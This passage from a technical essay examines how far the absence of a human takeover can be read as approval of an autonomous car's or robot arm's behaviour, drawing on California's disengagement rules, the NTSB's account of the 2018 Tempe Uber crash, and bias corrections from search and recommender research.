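Company B's cars make 2.4 times as many errors but drive three times as many miles per takeover. Its drivers' tolerance raises this figure in two ways, because they make fewer precautionary takeovers and let more errors pass.

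Routes can distort the comparison even if the drivers are identical. Suppose a car needs one takeover every 5,000 miles on freeways and one every 500 miles in a city. A company that does 90 percent of its driving on freeways would report about 2,630 miles per takeover, while one that does 90 percent in the city would report about 550 with the same car.

The old reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so nobody could correct for road type by calculating a separate rate for city streets.

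Comparing a company's disengagement rates over time avoids some of these problems, but only if its routes and its drivers' instructions stay the same. A company can double its miles per disengagement by moving to easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

### The rules since 2026

California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, as the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules replaced disengagement reports with several narrower measures. The DMV wrote in its statement of reasons that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed real failures with routine decisions and cautious practice. Companies had lobbied against extending the reports.

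The rules in the DMV's *Order to Adopt* require a monthly report of every takeover that a test driver makes in response to a relevant system failure, which is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The requirement starts 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be August 26, 2026, if they took effect on the day they were adopted.

Companies must also report crashes and the miles they drive. For driverless tests, they report cars that get stuck in a travel lane until someone moves them. The new measures include hard braking, which the California DMV described in its proposal as slowing by at least 3 meters per second while decelerating at more than 5 meters per second squared, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher.

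In the example, leaving out precautionary takeovers puts the companies in the right order. Company A reports 48 failures, or one every 2,083 miles, and Company B reports 60, or one every 1,667 miles. But the gap is still too small, because Company B's drivers don't intervene in half of its errors. If they caught only 40 of the 120, Company B would report one failure every 2,500 miles and again look better than Company A.

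The new measure therefore corrects for drivers who take over too readily, but not for drivers who take over too rarely. It may also lose useful information, because a driver who takes over early when a cyclist looks unsteady may have prevented a crash even though nothing had malfunctioned.

Hard braking and crashes can be counted whether or not the driver notices an error, but crashes are rare. If one in 100 missed errors led to a crash, Company B would expect 0.6 crashes in 100,000 miles and would more likely than not report none. Over a million miles, it would expect 6, compared with 0.2 for Company A, and the difference would be fairly clear.

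According to the California DMV, a company must also complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before it can test an ordinary car without one. By the same reasoning as for the 250-meter road, 50,000 miles without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in 17,000 miles. The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety, but the state also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by other evidence.

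### The takeover that came too late in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

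| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 19 minutes | The operator turns automated driving back on after a disengagement |
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
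| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It held back braking for one second because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The system didn't alert the operator during that second, although Uber was relying on the operator to intervene.

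The takeover log would have shown 19 minutes of uninterrupted driving, or about 11,500 steps at ten steps per second, followed by one takeover. EIL with a 15-step window would label all but the last 1.5 seconds "good enough", including most of the time in which the system was misclassifying the pedestrian. Kendall and colleagues' reward would do little better, because with their discount the end of the drive would lower the value of the step at which the system first detected her by only about 0.3 percent. Their discount was meant for a much slower car, and the NTSB's findings don't suggest that Uber trained its software in either way. But any method that treats non-intervention as approval would have the same problem with this log.

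In this case a camera recorded where the operator was looking, which the log did not. The NTSB found that while the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Earlier in the trip, on the same section of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

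The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her, and it described the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also faulted Uber's oversight. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed operators' behavior afterwards, although it could. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, so an operator had good reason to expect another uneventful trip.

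After a takeover, Uber's operators could press one of two icons on a tablet to indicate whether the situation had been hazardous or the car had merely behaved oddly. Like the levels in LfDI, these tags distinguish serious takeovers from minor ones, but they give no information about the minutes in which nobody took over. The video could have provided it. After the crash, Uber started to monitor operators' attention in real time and brought back the second operator.

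A count of disengagements also would not have shown how serious this one was, because a takeover 0.02 seconds before a fatal impact counts the same as a takeover for an unsteady cyclist.

A similar takeover would probably count under California's new measure. The California DMV's definition includes degraded performance, and the reporting form lists the actions of other road users as a possible cause. A company could still argue that software like Uber's is limited but not malfunctioning, because the system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip and was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The company would have to report the crash itself in any case.

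### Replaying a takeover

A takeover hides what the car would have done next. A developer can try to find out by replaying the event in simulation, a method known as counterfactual replay:

1. Load the recorded positions and speeds of the car and everything around it at the moment of the takeover.
2. Remove the driver's action and let the driving policy continue.
3. Simulate how the other road users would have responded.
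4. Check whether the car hits anything, or how close it comes.

Replay could separate Company A's precautionary takeovers from its necessary ones, but the result depends heavily on the third step. If the simulated cyclists and drivers always get out of the way, nearly every takeover looks unnecessary. A takeover can also be justified when no crash would have followed, for example if the car was about to run a red light on an empty road.

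California's new rules require companies to report every relevant failure regardless of what a simulation predicts about the outcome, so they can't use replay to shorten their reports. This is a sensible precaution, since the company running the simulation would benefit from a low count.

In Tempe the useful question is the reverse one, whether an earlier takeover would have prevented the crash. The NTSB's data allow a rough calculation. About 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 meters away and traveling at 20 meters per second. The police estimated that it could brake at about 9 meters per second squared on that road, so its stopping distance was

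$$\frac{20^2}{2\times 9} \approx 22 \text{ meters}$$

That left the operator 52 meters, or 2.6 seconds, to react. The car's video first shows the pedestrian two seconds before impact, when the car was about 38 meters away. If the operator could not have seen her sooner, the operator would have had only about 0.8 seconds to react.

The answer therefore depends on when the pedestrian became visible. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found visibility considerably better than in the video. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The vehicle's recordings supplied only part of the information about what a person could see that is needed for the replay.

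Replaying takeovers also doesn't uncover Company B's 60 missed errors, because none of them led to a takeover. A developer has to search the uninterrupted driving for them, for instance by looking for hard braking or pedestrians who came unusually close.

### What carries over to arms and humanoids

A company that reports how many hours its robot arms work between takeovers has the same problem as Company A, because the figure depends on the operators' tolerance and the mix of tasks as well as the policy. To make the figure more useful, the company should record the hours spent on each kind of task. California's old reports didn't break driving down by type of road in this way. Operators can also mark takeovers that weren't the robot's fault, as the safety driver did in Kendall and colleagues' study.

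Traffic law gives autonomous cars a standard that doesn't depend on the safety driver's judgment. Running a red light is wrong even if the driver lets it happen, and California police can issue a notice to the company under the new rules. No law determines whether Ana's 2 centimeters or Ben's 5 is the right limit for a misplaced carton. A company can set its own limits and check them with sensors, but it would have to do so for every task.

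Crash reports give regulators evidence that doesn't depend on the safety driver's judgment, but they still need interpretation. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that the NTSB lists for Uber's test cars in the 18 months before Tempe, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car. The count alone doesn't show whether the way the test cars drove made these collisions more likely. Robot arms seldom leave such a record, since nobody has to report damage such as a bruised tomato. But someone can inspect each piece of an arm's work later, whereas a near miss on the road leaves nothing to inspect.

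Safety drivers share some of the physical risk of a crash, which should encourage them to pay attention. Remote operators don't, so their non-intervention may be weaker evidence of approval. The Tempe crash suggests that the difference may be smaller than it seems. The operator was in the car but still watched her phone, and she was unhurt in the crash, which killed a pedestrian. One crash can't show how much shared risk helps on average, but this one shows that shared risk doesn't guarantee attention.

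A car that stops in traffic can create a new hazard, so a safety driver has a reason to let mildly poor driving continue. A robot arm can often pause in place while its operator takes a few seconds to look. This makes intervening easier, so non-intervention is better evidence of approval for an arm than for a car. Humanoids are somewhere in between, since one that freezes mid-step may fall over.

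## Correcting for missing feedback, as search and recommender systems do

Search logs and takeover logs are both ambiguous when a person does nothing. Someone may not click on a search result because they disliked it or never saw it, just as an operator may not interrupt a robot's action because it was acceptable or because they didn't notice it. Researchers who study search engines and recommender systems (which suggest things such as songs or films) have developed several corrections for this problem that could carry over to robots.

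Developers often treat a missing click as dislike but a missing takeover as approval. Search engines therefore underrate good results that users never saw, while robots overrate bad actions that supervisors didn't notice.

Suppose a robot arm places 500 cartons in a front row, in full view of the operator's camera, and 500 in a back row that a shelf mostly hides. It places 50 cartons badly in each row. The operator takes over in 80 percent of the bad placements in the front row and 20 percent of those in the back, and never takes over needlessly. The log shows 40 takeovers in the front row and 10 in the back, so the robot appears to make four times as many bad placements in the front row as in the back.

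### Eye tracking and position bias

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recorded students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. The effect of a result's position on how often it is clicked is called position bias. Before clicking on the top result, students had looked at the second 57 percent of the time and at the sixth only 4 percent of the time, so not clicking on the sixth result is much weaker evidence of dislike than not clicking on the second.

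People also defer to the ranking when they do look. In a follow-up with 16 students, some saw Google's top two results swapped. When independent judges preferred the second result shown, these students clicked only on the first in 10 cases and only on the second in 7. The numbers are small, but the unswapped group showed the same tendency. An operator may similarly see a doubtful grip but assume that a usually reliable robot has it under control. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, reports a decline in users' trust in the ranking, so a correction that fits one year's log may not fit the next year's.

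Joachims and colleagues inferred preferences from some of the missing clicks. If someone clicks on the third result but not the second, they have probably seen the second and preferred the third. These inferred preferences agreed with a human judge 80.8 percent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5 percent of the time.

The rule is harder to apply to takeovers. A takeover shows that the operator was watching at that moment, but the steps just before it are the most likely to be mislabeled if the operator reacts slowly. The steps just after the operator hands back control might be a better choice, since the operator has been concentrating on the robot, but this would need testing.

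### Confidence instead of hard labels

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for television shows from the viewing records of about 300,000 set-top boxes. They separated a viewer's presumed preference from their confidence in it. The preference $p$ is 1 if the viewer watched any of the show and 0 otherwise. The confidence is

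$$c = 1 + \alpha r$$

where $r$ is how many times the viewer watched the show and α is a constant, for which 40 worked well. An unwatched show counts as disliked with a confidence of 1, and a show watched once counts as liked with a confidence of 41. Training multiplies each squared prediction error by its confidence, so a wrong guess about an unwatched show costs little.

To test the model, they ranked all the shows for each viewer and noted the positions of those the viewer watched the following week. A random order would put these shows 50 percent of the way down the list on average. The model put them at 10.5 percent without confidence weights and 8.6 percent with them. This is good evidence that the weights help predict viewing, but the test couldn't show whether viewers disliked the shows they hadn't watched.

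One of their adjustments deals with a problem very close to implicit approval. A viewer who doesn't change the channel may be enjoying the program or may have fallen asleep. Hu and colleagues therefore multiply the viewing time of the t-th show after a channel change by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2t-6}}$$

The first show keeps 98 percent of its weight, the third 50 percent and the fifth about 2 percent. A robot developer could likewise give uninterrupted steps less weight the longer it has been since the operator last touched the controls. But a good policy needs few interventions, so it produces long uninterrupted stretches, and this rule would discard most of them.

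Lowering the weight of all uninterrupted placements equally strengthens the evidence against bad placements, but it also gives needless takeovers more influence. In the shelf example, takeovers make up 80 percent of the labels on bad placements in the front row and 20 percent in the back. If each uninterrupted placement has a tenth of the weight of a takeover, takeovers' shares of the weighted evidence rise to 98 and 71 percent. The learner then gets mostly negative evidence about bad placements in both rows, but still rates the same fault as milder in the back row. If the operator also interrupted 2 percent of good placements, those takeovers would make up 17 percent of the weighted evidence about good placements.

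### Modeling what a person saw

An exposure model estimates separately whether a person saw an item and whether they liked it. In *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015) treat exposure as a hidden variable. A click proves that the person saw the item. Without a click, the model has to estimate the chance that they did. In a simplified form, let μ be the chance that a person sees an item and q the chance that they click on it if they do. Then

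$$P(\text{seen}\mid\text{no click}) = \frac{\mu(1-q)}{\mu(1-q)+(1-\mu)}$$

Suppose that μ, the probability that a user sees a song, is 0.5. If a fan of a band would click on its song 90 percent of the time after seeing it, a missing click leaves only a 9 percent chance that the fan saw it. For someone who would click 10 percent of the time, the chance is 47 percent. The model therefore gives the fan's missing click little weight as evidence of dislike.

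Liang and colleagues tested the model on data about songs, scientific papers, bookmarks and visits to places. It ranked items slightly better than the confidence weights of Hu and colleagues on three of the four datasets and slightly worse on the visits. The results were very sensitive to the value of μ when the researchers fixed it in advance. Extra information about exposure helped. For example, the topics a scientist usually reads about indicate which other papers the scientist has probably come across.

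For a robot, the extra information could be the camera view or the operator's gaze. Suppose the model has learned from the front row that the operator takes over in 90 percent of the bad placements they notice. The 20 percent takeover rate behind the shelf then implies that the operator notices about 22 percent of the bad placements there. If a bad placement behind the shelf passes without a takeover, the chance that the operator noticed it is only about 3 percent.

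To reach that conclusion, the model needs evidence that the placement was bad. Recommenders get such evidence from a person's other choices and from other people. In the shelf example, it comes from the front row, where the same fault happens in full view. If a fault happened only in the back row, the model would have nothing to compare it with, and the missing takeovers would look like tolerance.

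### Dividing by the chance of a takeover

Inverse-propensity weighting gives more weight to feedback that was less likely to appear. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applies it to clicks on search results. In the paper's simplest model, the propensity is the probability that a person looks at a result in a given position. If people look at the tenth result 10 percent of the time, each click on it counts as ten.

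For a robot, the propensity p is the probability that a fault of a given kind would have produced a takeover. The estimated number of faults is

$$\hat N = \sum_{\text{takeovers } i}\frac{1}{p_i}$$

A fault adds 1/p to the sum with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1. The shelf example works out as follows:

| | Front row | Back row |
|---|---|---|
| Bad placements | 50 | 50 |
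| Propensity | 80% | 20% |
| Takeovers in the log | 40 | 10 |
| Weight of each takeover | 1.25 | 5 |
| Estimated bad placements | 50 | 50 |

RLIF could use the same weights. If the operator takes over immediately or not at all, RLIF's average reward for a bad placement is −0.8 in the front row and −0.2 in the back. Dividing each penalty by its propensity makes both averages −1.

This estimate shows how often it would be wrong to treat an uninterrupted placement as approved. It doesn't make that assumption itself, just as the search version doesn't assume that unclicked results are irrelevant. In the front row, 10 of the 460 uninterrupted placements were bad (2.2 percent), compared with 40 of 490 in the back row (8.2 percent), though the weights can't identify which 40.

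The correction is also less precise where the operator's view is poor. In the example, the operator catches exactly 10 of the 50 faults behind the shelf, but chance alone would often make it 7 or 13, and the estimate would then be 35 or 65 instead of 50.

Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks. A ranker that ignored position bias hardly improved with more data, while the weighted ranker approached the performance of one trained on complete expert ratings. With few clicks, the unweighted ranker did better because large weights add noise. They then compared the two on a working search engine for scientific articles by mixing both rankers' results in one list. Users clicked more on the weighted ranker's results for 95 queries and more on the unweighted ranker's for 60, with 102 ties. This is good evidence that even a simple estimate of what people look at can help.

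A small seven-day experiment measured the propensities by swapping the search engine's top result with one from a random position among the first 21. A result is equally relevant wherever it appears, so the drop in its clicks at a lower position shows how much less often people look there.

A robot developer could switch on a second camera behind the shelf in randomly selected runs. If the camera raised takeovers there from 2 to 8 percent of placements, the propensity without it would be a quarter of the propensity with it. Such a ratio is enough to rank search results, because multiplying all the propensities by the same constant doesn't change the order. The ratio would also show that the two rows are equally bad. But the developer needs the actual propensities to count the false approvals.

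### When the weights give the wrong answer

The proof requires that every relevant result have a propensity above zero and that propensities depend only on information the developer can observe. A propensity that varies with an operator's unrecorded fatigue violates the second condition.

A wrong propensity distorts the estimate most when it is too low. If the developer assumed a propensity of 5 percent behind the shelf, the 10 takeovers would give an estimate of 200 faults. Assuming 40 percent would give 25, which is also wrong but closer than the uncorrected 10. Joachims and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in their simulations. A common precaution, called clipping, is to set a minimum propensity, which makes the estimate steadier but biased.

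An operator may take over needlessly because the view is poor, and five such takeovers behind the shelf would add 25 faults that never happened. Search engines mostly avoid this problem because people seldom click on a result they haven't seen.

A takeover also ends the fault, while a click doesn't change whether the other results are relevant. Faults that nobody catches therefore last longer and fill more steps, so a developer who wants to count faults should weight whole faults and not single steps. If a fault lasts 31 steps and the operator has an independent chance of catching it at each one, an 80 percent chance overall corresponds to about 5 percent per step. Dividing by the per-step figure would count each takeover as 20 faults instead of 1.25.

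Reweighting can't reveal a fault that never leads to a takeover. The remote operator couldn't feel the hard grip that bruised tomatoes, so the log contained no takeovers to reweight, and it would have looked the same however many tomatoes the grip bruised. Dividing zero takeovers by any assumed nonzero propensity still gives zero, and dividing by the true propensity is undefined because it is also zero.

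### Disappointing results on real search logs

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, tested the standard corrections on data from Baidu, a Chinese search engine. They found strong position bias using several estimation methods. Correcting for it made click predictions more accurate but didn't consistently improve the ranking as judged by experts.

The corrections made little difference with small ranking models, but propensity weighting did clear harm with language models trained from scratch. Scores in the table are higher when relevant results are nearer the top, and a random order scores about 6.7.

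| Training method | No correction | Propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Compares the results in a list | 8.48 | 7.45 |

Hager and colleagues couldn't settle on one cause. People may choose results in more complicated ways than the model assumes, and the experts may not have wanted the same things as the users. The experts also rated many documents that ranked too low for users to have seen. The researchers stress that the results apply only to this dataset.

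MILE's operator model predicted people's takeovers better than the alternatives did. But better takeover predictions don't necessarily produce a better policy, just as better click predictions don't necessarily produce better rankings.

Learning the propensities from the same log is also risky. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) reports that propensities learned from real search clicks didn't decrease down the page as expected. The researchers instead set the weights from the ratio of clicks at each position, giving the tenth result a weight of 2.51. These weights are rough, because lower results may also get fewer clicks for being less relevant.

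*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) explains when a model can separate the two effects. The same documents, or documents with similar features, must appear in different positions, and these overlaps must link all the positions. If a fault happens only behind the shelf, 10 takeovers could mean 50 faults at a propensity of 20 percent or about 12 at 80 percent.

In earlier work, models trained on clicks from a better search engine produced worse rankings. A study of this pattern found that the search engine's ordering does no harm if the model describes users' behavior perfectly. If the model is wrong, the ordering can amplify its errors, especially when those errors are related to where documents appear. Weighting the training examples to offset the search engine's placement of documents reduced the problem.

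A similar feedback loop could affect robots, because each policy determines which faults the operator can catch next. Suppose each round of training removes the same share of faults in each row as the operator catches there. After three rounds, the 50 faults in the front row have fallen to 0.4 on average, but the back row still has about 26. The operator is as attentive as before but now catches only 21 percent of all faults, down from 50 percent. A developer who still assumed 50 percent would estimate that 11 faults remain instead of 26.

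Some robot methods resemble parts of these corrections. Sirius gives uninterrupted steps less weight than interventions, and in LfDI, operators report how late they took over. But neither method divides takeovers by a measured propensity, nor do EIL, RLIF or MILE. The evidence for and against doing so comes from click data.

### Reviewing a random sample of uninterrupted stretches

A developer can measure the propensities by having someone check a random sample of the placements that nobody interrupted. Unlike a test with planted faults, a random review covers whatever faults the robot makes.

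In the shelf example, a reviewer checks 20 percent of the uninterrupted placements in each row. Each bad placement in the sample stands for five in the log.

| | Front row | Back row |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted placements | 460 | 490 |
| Placements reviewed | 92 | 98 |
| Bad placements found | 2 | 8 |
| Estimated missed faults | 10 | 40 |
| Takeovers | 40 | 10 |
| Estimated propensity | 40/50 = 80% | 10/50 = 20% |

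The developer can then use a measured value in the false-approval formula instead of a guess. The measurement is rough, though, because finding 8 bad placements among 98 is consistent with about 20 to 75 missed faults in the back row, and so with a propensity of about 12 to 33 percent.

Random review also helps with faults that never lead to a takeover. The developer sets each stretch's probability of being sampled, so it is known and above zero even when the operator's propensity to take over is zero. Joachims and colleagues make the same point about experts who rate a random sample of search results.

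Rare faults make this expensive. Suppose that a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 uninterrupted placements. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the reviewer has to check

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 3{,}000$$

placements. At ten seconds each, that takes more than eight hours. Finding one fault shows that the problem exists but says little about the propensity. To estimate the fault's frequency to within about 20 percent, the reviewer needs roughly 96 examples, which means checking about 96,000 placements in 267 hours.

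The developer can save time by reviewing a larger share of the placements where the operator's view was poor. If the reviewer checks half of the back row and one in twenty of the front row, each bad placement found counts as 2 in the back and 20 in the front. This keeps the estimate correct on average and focuses most of the review where the operator probably missed faults.

The reviewer needs better information than the operator had, such as footage from a camera behind the shelf or a measurement of the finished row. Otherwise the reviewer will miss many of the faults the operator missed.

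The reviewer's standard may also differ from the supervisor's. If Ana reviews Ben's log, she will count a carton 3 centimeters off its mark as a missed fault, although Ben may have seen it and accepted it. The estimated propensity then reflects both Ben's inattention and his tolerance. Ben could instead review a random sample of his own uninterrupted placements, with a clear view and enough time. If he then called a placement unacceptable, he had missed it, been too slow to stop it, or thought it not worth a takeover.
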